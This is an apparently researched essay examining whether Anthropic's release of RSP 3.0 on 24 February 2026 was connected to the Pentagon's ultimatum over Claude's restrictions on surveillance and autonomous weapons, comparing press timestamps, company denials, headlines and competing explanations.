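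According to the Pentagon, the raid did not break Anthropic's rules. Michael wrote in March that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use that Anthropic had questioned. The raid was therefore not an example of the two restrictions hindering the Pentagon.

The question to Palantir made officials think about what would happen if Anthropic withdrew Claude. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael remembers defense leaders realizing how indispensable the company had become and seeing the risk of losing access. That risk is a more understandable reason for alarm than the question itself. Michael isn't a neutral witness, though. The Guardian and ProPublica reported that he had held stock in xAI, which was competing for the same classified work.

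### The dispute becomes public

Both sides were already making their case in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted unnamed people about the negotiations. In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise".

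The Pentagon's threats followed quickly. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute, Axios reports* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder, dates the first Axios story to Saturday 14 February, although the story's web address is dated 15 February. In the Axios story, a senior administration official said that "everything's on the table", including ending the partnership, but that the Pentagon would first need an orderly replacement.

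The two sides kept talking. On 15 February Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". In the subject line of the email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), he thanked Michael for a meeting, so the two sides had met shortly before.

The next day a senior Pentagon official went further, saying in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that Hegseth was "close" to designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that the department would punish the company "for forcing our hand like this". Another source said senior defense officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and had welcomed the chance for a public fight.

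When Anthropic published RSP 3.0 on the day of the ultimatum, it had known for eight days that Hegseth might use his most damaging penalty. Pressure from the Pentagon could therefore have affected Amodei's final approval of the new policy well before 24 February. But the threat came too late to explain the drafts that Anthropic employees had been reading since at least the turn of the year.

The commercial pressure also came more from the threatened penalty than from the contract. Losing the contract, worth at most $200 million, would have cost Anthropic little, since Axios put its annual revenue at $14 billion. The threatened designation could drive away the many customers that also did business with the military, when investors expected the company to go public.

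Politics made the dispute worse. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that suited it. The company promoted an AI safety bill in California while the White House was trying to override state AI laws. In January Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies the use of AI in war, called the dispute "as much of a political fight as a military use issue" in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

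Anthropic was also trying to improve its relations with the administration. It spent $3.1 million on lobbying and in February put Chris Liddell, an official from Trump's first term, on its board. It sought an investment from a fund in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, but the fund turned it down.

This background is some evidence that the policy change and the ultimatum had common causes. Anthropic partly blamed hostility to AI regulation for the end of its pause pledge, and the same hostility made the company unpopular with the officials it was negotiating with. But if Anthropic had been trying to please the administration, it had better concessions to offer than the pledge, such as dropping its support for the California bill.

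### When was the meeting arranged?

Axios reported on Monday 23 February that Hegseth had summoned Amodei to the Pentagon for the following morning. A senior defense official said Anthropic knew it was "not a get-to-know-you meeting". Another official said Hegseth would effectively be giving Amodei an ultimatum. Axios did not report when the summons had gone out.

The updated version of Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026) is time-stamped 4:38 p.m. UTC on 23 February, or 11:38 a.m. in Washington, so the meeting must have been arranged by then, and probably earlier. The Axios story of 16 February did not mention the meeting, but that is weak evidence that nobody had proposed it yet.

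So Anthropic had at least most of a day's notice of the meeting, and possibly several days. If RSP 3.0 was already finished, that was enough time to bring its release forward to coincide with the meeting, or to postpone it to avoid the coincidence. No source shows that Anthropic considered the meeting when it chose the date. If it had settled on 24 February before the summons arrived, the timing was accidental, unless it then kept the date because of the meeting.

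### The meeting of 24 February

According to Axios, Hegseth brought Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, Michael, Parnell, the department's general counsel Earl Matthews and Michael Duffy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Duffy's office was responsible for putting the "any lawful use" clause into contracts. Amodei came with Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. The government has not disputed her description of the meeting.

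According to Heck, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Axios reported that Hegseth also refused to let any company object to individual uses.

Hegseth brought up the Maduro raid. Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised concerns about it with Palantir. He repeated that Claude could support automated missile defense, but did not give way on the two restrictions. One defense official called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source called it cordial and said nobody raised their voice.

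At the end of the meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its products by Friday 27 February. The court order puts the deadline at 5:00 p.m. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) and most press reports put it at 5:01 p.m., the time a senior Pentagon official gave afterwards.

### The threatened penalties

Accounts of the threats differ more. Heck said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its affiliates or any other federal agency. Hegseth warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the two restrictions.

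In Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026), a person close to the discussion said Hegseth had raised the possibility of canceling the company's contract. A Pentagon official told the same reporter about harsher threats to blacklist the company and to force it to supply the military. In Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), people familiar with the matter described both a designation and use of the Defense Production Act.

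The accounts also disagree about whether Hegseth meant to choose between the penalties. Heck and Axios present them as alternatives. The senior Pentagon official who spoke to reporters afterwards said Hegseth would both invoke the Defense Production Act and designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Heck's account is the best evidence of what Hegseth said in the room, because she was there and the government has not contested it. The official may have made the threat sound stronger for reporters.

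A designation implies that Anthropic's products are too dangerous for sensitive military systems, while compelling the company to supply them implies that the military cannot do without them. Anthropic's complaint called the two punishments "apparently contradictory." The court later counted the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

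The threats are partly compatible. An army may depend on a supplier it does not trust, and may want to force it to deliver while looking for a replacement. The threats also make sense as alternatives in bargaining, since Amodei would understand from them that he could neither keep his restrictions nor leave with his business intact. But if Hegseth believed that Anthropic might sabotage its model, it would have been odd to order its engineers to adapt it for the military. A remark by another defense official before the meeting fits the evidence better. He told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic because "we need them and we need them now".

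Experts also disagreed about whether the Defense Production Act could legally be used this way. One defense consultant thought Anthropic could argue that the act speeds up production of goods already on the market, whereas the Pentagon wanted software made specially for government work.

None of these accounts of the meeting mentions the RSP. Michigan Public's article is about surveillance and autonomous weapons, although its description of the threat as a response to Anthropic's "refusal to loosen its safety standards" could be read as a reference to the RSP. Heck also said Hegseth did not call Anthropic's models unsafe, insecure or open to compromise, so Hegseth apparently did not raise the subjects the RSP covers.

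Both sides were briefing journalists within hours, and both described a meeting about two clauses in a contract. If Anthropic had offered to drop the pause pledge as a concession, its spokespeople could have cited the offer to show flexibility, and Pentagon officials could have claimed a victory. But nobody has published a transcript, and Amodei could have mentioned the new policy without anyone reporting it.

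## What was published on 24 and 25 February, and what Anthropic said about a link

Anthropic announced RSP 3.0 within hours of Amodei's meeting with Hegseth. Nobody has published a full account of the day, but timestamps on news sites and a web forum settle most of the order. In Washington time, which in February is five hours behind UTC, it went roughly like this:

| Time in Washington | Event |
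|---|---|
| Morning, hour unknown | Hegseth meets Amodei and sets the Friday deadline |
| About 1:25 p.m. | Axios reports the deadline |
| 3:00 p.m. | TIME publishes its exclusive on the new policy |
| By 3:48 p.m. | Anthropic's announcement is online |
| With the announcement or later, hour unknown | Karnofsky publishes his defense of the policy |

Hegseth had summoned Amodei for Tuesday morning, but the Axios story about the outcome gave only the day of the meeting. That story came out early in the afternoon. Newsquawk's *US War Secretary Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down* (2026), an entry in a headline service for traders, is marked 6:25 p.m. without a time zone. The time is probably GMT, which would be 1:25 p.m. in Washington. A reader copied the full Axios text to the Effective Altruism Forum at 19:19, presumably UTC, or 2:19 p.m. in Washington. If Newsquawk were using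 Washington time, its entry would have appeared four hours after the forum post, which is unlikely for a service for traders.

The time for TIME's article comes from the wiki entry about it, which is the only source for it.

Anthropic dated its announcement but gave no time. *Anthropic Unveils RSP Version 3 with Major AI Safety Overhaul* (Kim, 2026), a story about the new policy on a cryptocurrency news site, is stamped 20:48 on 24 February. A copy on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, is stamped 04:48 on 25 February. That eight-hour difference would be expected if the news site used UTC and the exchange used Singapore time. In that case, the story appeared at 3:48 p.m. in Washington, and Anthropic's post must have been up by then.

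Anthropic probably posted its announcement at about 3 p.m., since a company that gives a magazine an exclusive normally waits until the article is out. But no timestamp rules out an earlier time.

Only one source gives an exact time for the announcement, and it is unreliable. *The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff* (2026), an anonymous document posted online, puts Anthropic's "capitulation" at 9:06 a.m. on 24 February and its own last update at 9:08. But it also describes how the meeting ended, which Axios did not report until the afternoon, and cites legal commentary on the threats, so it more likely dates from the next morning.

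The ultimatum almost certainly came first, though only by hours, which still left Anthropic enough time to hold back the finished policy. Doing so would have been awkward, because TIME had probably interviewed Kaplan and collected Painter's reaction by then, and Anthropic would have had to ask the magazine to delay its exclusive. The arrangement with TIME also makes it unlikely that Anthropic picked the date after the meeting, but it could have done so after the summons, which had gone out by the previous morning.

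Karnofsky began *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by saying that Anthropic had released the policy "today", so he posted it with the announcement or after it. He is unlikely to have written it that afternoon, because it runs to thousands of words and answers about twenty questions, including some that people had asked when commenting on previews.

### What Anthropic said, and to whom

Anthropic commented on the meeting before it faced any questions about a link. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had continued "good-faith conversations about our usage policy", and Fortune (2026) received a similar statement. The spokesperson did not mention the RSP. Axios had the statement by 2:19 p.m., when few people outside the company can have known that a new RSP was coming, so it probably wasn't an attempt to head off suspicion, although Anthropic knew what it was about to publish.

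The denials followed that evening and the next day. The best known is in The Wall Street Journal. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols*, published on 25 February, reports that Anthropic told the Journal the change was unrelated to its negotiations with the Pentagon. *The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff*, which lists the Journal among its sources, attributes the same denial to a spokeswoman. In this account, she also said the change would help Anthropic compete in an "uneven policy backdrop" where each company must decide for itself how much protection is enough.

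The document is a weak source, but it matches Gizmodo's account of the denial, and the explanation resembles what Anthropic wrote in its announcement. If the quotation is accurate, the spokeswoman denied a link to the contract talks and blamed government policy in the same statement. Her denial would then leave open whether Anthropic's policy change and the ultimatum had common political causes, and her mention of government policy comes close to naming one.

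An Anthropic spokesperson also told the German broadcaster DW that the policy shift was unrelated to the Pentagon negotiations (*Pentagon pressures Anthropic in escalating AI showdown*, 2026). DW published the article on 25 February and updated it two days later. Its update note lists a statement by Amodei and a comment by Michael as the new material, so the denial was probably in the original. If so, two news organizations got the same answer from the company in the first day or so.

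CNN's evidence is weaker because its source is unnamed. In *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco cite "a source familiar with the matter", who said the policy change was unrelated to the Pentagon discussions. They don't say whether this person works for Anthropic. They also quote an Anthropic spokesperson, who called the new policy the company's strongest yet on "public accountability and transparency" and said that Anthropic had always expected to revise it quickly. The quoted part of the statement doesn't mention the Pentagon.

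The Journal and DW both heard from Anthropic's press office, and CNN's source may have been someone there speaking without attribution, so the reports should not be counted as three independent sources. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in denying a link. It was saying publicly that week that it would not give in to the Pentagon, and admitting that the threats had led it to change its safety policy would have wrecked that position.

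The denials are also very short, and none includes a fact an outsider could check, such as the date of the board's vote or the day Anthropic and TIME agreed on publication. All three concern the policy change itself, so they could be true even if somebody at Anthropic had chosen that Tuesday for publication with the Pentagon in mind. None of the three outlets reports having asked separately about the date.

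Anthropic's denials that the ultimatum caused the change are believable mainly because they fit the evidence that employees were reading similar drafts months earlier, and they would carry little weight without it. They are almost no evidence about whether the ultimatum affected the release date.

### What Anthropic and TIME left out

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* points out that neither Anthropic's announcement nor TIME's article mentions the Pentagon's pressure. The two omissions are not equally important.

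Anthropic's announcement did not mention its dispute with the Pentagon. The closest it came was a general remark that the company wanted a conversation with government grounded in, among other things, "national security interests", and in context that remark is about AI safety legislation. Anthropic had good reasons to leave the dispute out whether or not there was a link, since mentioning it would have either suggested a false link or drawn attention to a real one that the company would have wanted to hide.

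TIME had no such reason to keep quiet. The dispute had been in the news for ten days, and a reporter who suspected that it explained the new policy could have asked Kaplan about it. Either the reporter did not suspect this or TIME found nothing worth printing. But Axios reported the ultimatum only about an hour and a half before TIME published, so TIME may have finished its article before the ultimatum became public. The omission is therefore only slight evidence against a link.

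Karnofsky answered the question "Why did you have to do this now" directly, without referring to the Pentagon. He was writing for readers who follow AI safety closely and who had mostly asked him why Anthropic had not waited longer. The post does not show whether he had any say in the date.

### The two versions of CNN's story

The Canadian news channel CP24 carried an early version of CNN's story, and the Colorado station KRDO carried an updated one. Most of the text is identical, but the two versions differ on the question of a link.

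In the early version, CNN wrote that it was "not clear" that the change was related to Tuesday's meeting. In the updated version, Duffy and Eadicicco replaced that remark with the unnamed source's denial. They also added the Anthropic spokesperson's statement, replacing a line that said the spokesperson had not immediately responded to a request for comment.

CNN first said it didn't know whether the policy change and the ultimatum were linked, and later cited one person who said they weren't, so it did not retract an earlier claim. The update that added this denial also added Anthropic's first comment, which is a reason to suspect that the denial came from the company too. It isn't proof, because reporters often hear from several people between versions of a story.

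In CNN's early version, a paragraph beginning with "But" follows the statement that the link was "not clear", and gives the reasons from Anthropic's blog post. The "But" makes sense there because the company had offered its own explanation. CNN kept it in the update, where it follows the denial and the details of the ultimatum. Readers could now take Anthropic's complaint about the political climate as a reply to the denial, and think CNN was hinting that the source was wrong. More likely, an editor replaced one sentence and left the next one unchanged.

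The two versions of CNN's report support different answers to this question, so it matters which one is quoted. The early version, which can still be found online, supports saying that nobody knows whether there was a link, while the later one supports saying that a source denies there was one.

### "A day after"

CNN also left a mistake in its revised article. Both versions date Anthropic's blog post and the ultimatum to Tuesday, but later say that the change "comes a day after" Hegseth set the deadline. The official list of versions on Anthropic's website confirms that RSP 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the day of the meeting.

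The mistake probably began with newsroom habit. A reporter working on Wednesday would naturally write that Tuesday's meeting had happened a day earlier and treat the policy change as Wednesday's news. To readers, the change would then look like a concession made the day after the threat.

Many people may have read the sentence, because CNN supplies its stories to local stations. Ground News, a site that groups coverage of the same event, listed versions of this story from the station WLWT and 11 other outlets. It is unknown whether they all printed the wrong interval.

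NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* dates the announcement to Wednesday 25 February, possibly because of the time difference. India is ten and a half hours ahead of Washington, so 3 p.m. on Tuesday in Washington was 1:30 a.m. on Wednesday in Delhi, while a morning meeting at the Pentagon fell on Tuesday evening in Delhi. An Indian editor using local time could therefore have correctly dated the two events to different days.

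Gizmodo wrote on Wednesday that Anthropic had announced the change "on Tuesday" and that the Pentagon had issued its ultimatum "just yesterday". Both dates are correct, but a hurried reader might not notice that they are the same day.

Anthropic changed its policy by mid-afternoon on the same day as Amodei's morning meeting at the Pentagon. If the meeting had prompted the change as a concession, he would have had only those few hours to talk to his board and decide, with TIME's article ready to run. A change on Wednesday would have given him overnight to do so.

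*The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff* makes the opposite error. It places all the events in one morning and treats their closeness as proof of a link: "The timeline speaks for itself". It also wrongly claims that Anthropic's two restrictions were "rooted in its Responsible Scaling Policy", when they belong to the usage policy. If they had been part of the RSP, weakening it on the day of the ultimatum would have looked like surrender. The paper concludes that Hegseth no longer needed the penalties he had threatened, but two days after the ultimatum Amodei publicly refused to drop either restriction.

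Other outlets got the date right. DW wrote that Anthropic had announced the change on the same day as the meeting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Overhauls Core Tenet of Its Safety Policy* dates it to Tuesday 24 February.

### Headlines and findings

Engadget's article correctly places both stories on Tuesday, but its headline says Anthropic weakened its pledge "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign". Strictly, "in the wake of" means only "after", but most readers will take it to mean "because of". The article encourages that reading by saying that Anthropic "then chose" the same day to drop the pledge.

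Engadget offers no evidence of a link beyond the coincidence. It suggests that Kaplan's remarks could be the latest example of a start-up's ethics becoming grayer as its value rises, and notes that Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion. That argument is about commercial pressure and doesn't depend on Hegseth having called Amodei to Washington.

Gizmodo went furthest in suggesting a link. Its headline described Anthropic as rolling back its safety protocols while waiting to learn whether "It's Being Drafted by the Army". After reporting the denial to the Journal, the article adds that it is "hard not to read the change in that light". It cites the news that Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defense as a further sign of compromise, but that offer concerned the usage policy and has no bearing on why Anthropic rewrote the RSP. Gizmodo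 concedes that the change was possibly, "maybe even likely", always going to happen, and that it might have come that week regardless.

Several outlets used the word "amid". NDTV used it in its headline, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* describes the change as coming amid threats from the Defense Department. Duffy and Eadicicco's headline uses "in the middle of". These phrases are accurate, since Anthropic did change its policy during the dispute, but they also let an editor mention both events together without showing that they are connected. NDTV's article attributes the change to competition and describes the deadline as the "backdrop".

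Other editors left the Pentagon out of their headlines and named a different cause. Semafor wrote that Anthropic was easing its restrictions to avoid slowing development. GigaLaw's headline, *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment*, gave competition as the reason. These headlines are better supported than those that mentioned the Pentagon, because Kaplan had said on the record that competition was part of the reasoning, but they still rely on the company's own account of its motives.

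None of these outlets reported a document showing that the dispute caused the change or influenced its date, or quoted a witness, named or unnamed, who said it did. CNN, DW, Engadget, Gizmodo and NDTV did not quote any Pentagon official on the RSP. Apart from the company's official statements, the only source any of them cited on the question was CNN's, who denied a link.

That absence would mean more if the reporters had had more time to investigate. In the first two days, most of them drew on TIME's interview, Axios' report and Anthropic's blog post, none of which could have revealed a private decision about timing. CNN was better placed because it also had a source who knew about the meeting with Hegseth. The source described Anthropic's position only in terms of autonomous weapons and surveillance.

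*The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic partly because of its decision to modify the safety policy. Sharma announced his departure in early February, so if the claim is true, staff knew of the decision before the Pentagon's first public threats in the middle of the month, though not before the private negotiations had deteriorated. The document is anonymous and has an impossible timestamp, so the claim needs a better source. In the lines the document quotes from his farewell letter, Sharma warns that "the world is in peril" and does not mention the policy.

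## The arguments for and against a connection

With no document or witness to go on, people who argued about a link had to reason from the date and from what each side stood to gain. There are four main explanations, and each predicts different evidence:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| RSP 3.0 was a concession to the Pentagon | The Pentagon got something it had asked for |
| Anthropic chose the date so that one story would bury or soften the other | The date was still open when Anthropic learned of the meeting |
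| Competition and a government hostile to AI regulation lay behind both events | Anthropic gives these pressures among its own reasons |
| The shared date was chance | Each side had its own reason for its date |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Shared pressures might explain why both events happened in early 2026, but not why they fell on the same Tuesday, which would still be due to either chance or a deliberate choice.

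### Who asserts a link

Very few commentators say outright that the events were connected. The blogger zecheng makes the plainest claim in *Anthropic Just Told You Who They Are. Believe Them*, listing three events of 24 February (the ultimatum, the rewritten policy and Anthropic's launch of plugins for business customers) and concluding that this was "Not a coincidence." The anonymous document that called the new policy a "capitulation" takes the same view, and both rely on the date as evidence.

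Some news sites only hinted at a connection. Gizmodo found it hard not to see a company "starting to compromise on its principles". Engadget called the Pentagon's campaign the "elephant in the room", but also asked whether the threatened penalties would scare Anthropic into compliance, so it evidently did not think the company had already complied.

Landymore wrote in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, on the technology site Futurism, that the timing "can't be overlooked". He raised capitulation only as a possibility, saying that if the policy was a capitulation, Kaplan did not see it that way. He then quoted Kaplan's remark that Anthropic was not making "any kind of U-turn". Kaplan had made that remark to TIME, whose article did not mention the Pentagon. Its placement in Landymore's article makes it look like a reply to the charge of giving in to Hegseth, but it is not evidence that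 anyone had asked Kaplan about that charge.

Many of the harshest critics said nothing about the timing. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI development, posted a two-line joke in which the Anthropic of 2024 promises to keep its safety promises and the Anthropic of 2026 says never mind. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, explained what the old pledge had meant. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covered both stories under separate headings and attributed the policy change to competition and profit. None of the three claimed a link to the Pentagon, although a reader who saw their criticism next to the week's other headlines could easily have inferred one.

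The people who discussed RSP 3.0 in most detail hardly mentioned the Pentagon either. In the long comment thread under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, nobody asked Karnofsky whether the two events were connected. One reader brought up the dispute to argue that most other AI companies would not stick to their principles under political pressure, and another mentioned the government's use of Claude with classified information in an argument about computer security.

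Mowshowitz collected many more reactions, including an exchange relevant to the timing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance, asked Thomas when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favorable environment. Thomas answered that companies rarely decide such things at one definite moment, and described "long-simmering drafts" of clearer policies "that took ages to ship". Neither man mentioned Hegseth. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for standing up to the Pentagon and treated the broken promise as a separate matter.

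These readers were suspicious, and some accused Anthropic of misleading them for years. They would probably have mentioned the Pentagon if they had thought it explained anything. But several had long expected the pledge to fail, so they already had an explanation. Their silence about the Pentagon is some evidence about the cause of the policy change, but very little about the release date.

### A concession to the Pentagon

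Hegseth wanted Anthropic to change its usage policy, and the pause pledge was in a different document. So if RSP 3.0 was a concession, it must have been a gesture of goodwill rather than an answer to his demand.

There is a reasonable case that Anthropic could have hoped to look like an easier partner by dropping its public promise to stop training dangerous models. The administration disliked much more about Anthropic than two clauses in a contract. In the Fortune article *In its fight with the Pentagon*, Kahn (2026) recalls that Sacks had attacked the company as part of a "doomer industrial complex". The promise was a very clear example of that outlook. It also made Anthropic a supplier that might one day stop producing new models, and Hegseth had told his officials in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

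The content of RSP 3.0 makes this unlikely. Sacks had complained that Anthropic used fear to obtain regulation, yet in the new policy Anthropic recommends much stricter safety standards for the whole industry. Karnofsky wrote that he wanted these to be rules he could tell governments to adopt and enforce if the political will appeared, and he compared the system he had in mind to the FDA, the US agency that approves drugs. He also agreed with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies". It is hard to see why Anthropic would publish this if it wanted to placate Sacks. Duffy and Eadicicco noted that Anthropic had also recently given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

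Kahn gives an example of an earlier Anthropic concession. In 2025 the company faced possible damages of tens of billions of dollars for using pirated books to train Claude. The copyright holders wanted money, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Kahn cites RSP 3.0 as another case of Anthropic putting commercial needs ahead of principle, but "in a different context", and then asks whether it will make a similar concession to the Pentagon. He was writing on the evening of 25 February, when he knew about both the new policy and the ultimatum, and he saw no sign that Anthropic was backing down.

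The Pentagon did not act as if it had won a concession. After Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February, Michael accused him on X of having a "God-complex" and wanting to control the military, according to Fortune (2026). The government announced its penalties the next day. This is only limited evidence against a connection, because Anthropic might have sincerely meant RSP 3.0 as a concession that Hegseth ignored and that therefore failed to prevent the penalties.

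Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, rejected the theory in an interview with CNN's Becky Anderson. According to CNN's summary, which does not give his reasons, he attributed the shift to Anthropic's confidence in its product rather than to military pressure. Horowitz knows the Pentagon well enough to judge whether the new policy would have been useful to it, but he was not involved in Anthropic's decision. His explanation also differs from Anthropic's. The company said that its tests could no longer show clearly whether its models were dangerous, which suggests uncertainty rather than confidence.

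Karnofsky's post also counts against the theory that the change was a concession to the Pentagon. He wrote that he had tried to ensure that Anthropic's messaging was honest about "why we're making this change". If the Pentagon was an important reason, either this was false or he did not know, even though he led the rewrite. Either is possible, but anyone who holds the theory must assume one of them, as well as a concession that gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for.

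### A chosen date

Anthropic might have written the policy for its own reasons and still chosen the release date with the Pentagon in mind. Engadget comes closest to alleging this, but it doesn't suggest what the company hoped to gain.

Apart from its date, almost nothing about the release suggests that Anthropic was trying to bury the policy change under a bigger story. Companies that want to bury news usually release it quietly, often late on a Friday. Anthropic gave TIME an exclusive on a Tuesday afternoon, made its chief science officer available to be quoted, and published a Roadmap, a Risk Report and a long announcement.

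Softening the news is more plausible. The people most likely to be angry about the change to the pause pledge were also likely to admire a company that refused to help with mass surveillance. Duffy and Eadicicco report that AI researchers were already applauding Anthropic's position on social media that Tuesday. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, had the kind of mixed reaction a publicist could have hoped for. He attacked the company for its "inevitable ultimate backtracking" but then said it deserved credit "for standing up to authoritarianism".

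Much of the goodwill came later, though. The open letter in which employees of OpenAI and Google supported Amodei appeared late on 26 February, after his refusal. On Monday, a publicist planning the release would have had to predict that he would refuse and that people would approve.

The shared date also obviously harmed Anthropic. Gizmodo began its article by sarcastically asking whether it would be a good time for an AI company known for safety to announce that it was rolling back its safety protocols while under threat from the military. By publishing that day, Anthropic let journalists combine the two stories and made itself look weak when it most wanted to look firm. This is a serious objection to the theory, but companies do misjudge publicity, so the harm does not prove that nobody planned the shared date.

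Anthropic learned of the meeting at least 27 hours before TIME published its article, which was enough time to move the release if the magazine agreed. Mowshowitz reported that the board had approved the policy only "very recently". That is consistent with a release date that was not settled until late, but also with one that everyone had agreed on in advance, with the board's vote scheduled just before it.

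Even if the date could still have been changed, Anthropic may have kept it without planning to use one story to manage coverage of the other. Someone at the company could have noticed the clash, disliked it and concluded that a delay would cause more trouble than it saved. The company's messages to TIME about the publication date would probably settle the matter.

Hegseth could also have picked the day to coincide with the policy's release, but he would have needed to know when Anthropic was going to publish, and nobody has reported that the company had told him. He also had little to gain from a second story about Anthropic on the day he was trying to isolate the company.

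### Shared causes

The third explanation passes its main test easily, since Anthropic cited both pressures as reasons when it announced the policy. Its employees gave similar reasons. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, wrote that RSP 3.0 was an attempt to find commitments that would work in a less promising environment than Anthropic had expected: "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point, which is sad." Hubinger said that the regulation he had counted on was now extremely unlikely. Thomas blamed changing political will, among other things.

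Karnofsky points out that companies introduced these policies in 2023, when hopes for strict AI regulation were near their peak. Well-known scientists had just warned of catastrophe, the British government was about to hold a summit on AI safety, and a US executive order on AI was coming. Anyone who extended that trend to 2026 would have expected much stricter regulation than there was.

Critics of Anthropic mostly accept that competition mattered, and some had predicted the result. Habryka says he repeatedly told people to assume that Anthropic would change its demanding security thresholds before it had to meet them, and that almost every employee he spoke to dismissed this. The Center for AI Safety describes a vicious circle in which companies loosen their commitments to keep up, which speeds up AI development and increases the pressure to loosen them further. It adds that none of Anthropic,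 OpenAI and Google DeepMind has a robust commitment not to release models it considers highly dangerous. If rivals that had no comparable fight with the Pentagon also lack such a commitment, the fight is not needed to explain why Anthropic lacks one.

This is good evidence about the policy change, but for competition to be a common cause, it must also have affected the ultimatum. To some extent it did. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Kahn quotes, said that Anthropic's bargaining power was limited because Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept the Pentagon's policy. The employees who signed the open letter complained that the government was trying to divide the companies. In both cases, Anthropic was weighing a restraint that it had adopted alone and that its rivals might not match.

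Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause but kept its two restrictions on Pentagon use. Kaplan's argument against unilateral commitments also implies that Anthropic should have accepted the "all lawful uses" term, since the Pentagon could eventually get what it wanted from someone else. So competition may explain why both restraints were under pressure, but not why Anthropic treated them differently. Mowshowitz offers a possible reason when he says he has more hope for an AI company taking a particular stand now than for one promising to take it later. The two restrictions applied to work the Pentagon wanted to do soon, whereas the pause was a promise about models that did not yet exist.

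The other proposed cause is political hostility. Landymore's article supports the two claims behind this explanation, that the lack of firm rules left Anthropic's rivals free to ignore the limits it had placed on itself, and that Amodei's campaign for such rules made him enemies in Washington.

The second half of that account is weaker than the first. Hegseth's memorandum applied to every AI supplier, so the Pentagon would have demanded the same term from a company it liked. Anthropic's unpopularity may help explain why the threats were so severe, or why officials welcomed a public fight, but it isn't needed to explain the demand.

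Williams and Freund raise a different doubt. They argue that if the problem is that no company can realistically be careful alone, Anthropic should be pressing for stronger regulation, and its efforts seem to fall short of what its own reasoning implies. They allow that the political environment makes this difficult. Either that environment mattered somewhat less to Anthropic's decision than the company implied, or it was also discouraging the company from lobbying harder. Their analysis does not mention the Pentagon.

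More generally, this explanation is hard to disprove, because the same two causes would have explained the release of RSP 3.0 just as well if Anthropic had published it in November or April.

### Chance

Anthropic's denials imply that the shared date was a coincidence, meaning that Anthropic and Hegseth chose their dates for unrelated reasons. Gizmodo conceded that the policy change might always have been due that week.

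Hegseth was not working to a fixed timetable. The think tank AEI points out that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk after only 53 of the 180 days in his memorandum. Anthropic had no known external deadline either. The timing could easily be a coincidence, but neither side can say that a rule required it to act when it did.

According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released later, staff first got access to an early version that same day, 24 February, after a review of its behavior. Some readers asked whether the new policy and the new model were connected, and why the first Risk Report under RSP 3.0 had not covered the model. One reader replied that if Anthropic had wanted to keep the model out of the report, it would have been safer to wait until the 25th to give staff access. The company may not have known yet how risky the model was.

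If the model did determine when Anthropic published the policy, the date had an internal reason and the overlap with the ultimatum was a coincidence. There is no more proof of this than of a plan involving the Pentagon. Zecheng treated the plugin launch as a third sign of a strategy, but Anthropic did not control the date of the ultimatum. The more a company does in an ordinary week, the more often one of its actions will fall on the same day as bad news, so patterns in its calendar are easy to find.

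### An illustrative calculation

How unlikely was the overlap? There were 20 weekdays from Monday 2 February to Friday 27 February. Suppose a day counts as having major news in the dispute if it brought a new threat, a summons, an ultimatum, a public refusal or a penalty. Five days qualify:

| Day | News |
|---|---|
| Monday 16 February | Axios reports that Hegseth is close to designating Anthropic a supply chain risk |
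| Monday 23 February | Axios reports that Hegseth has summoned Amodei |
| Tuesday 24 February | Hegseth delivers the ultimatum |
| Thursday 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| Friday 27 February | The government announces penalties |

Axios first reported a threat on a weekend, so that report does not count. The timeline of the dispute in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era* also begins its February entries on the 16th.

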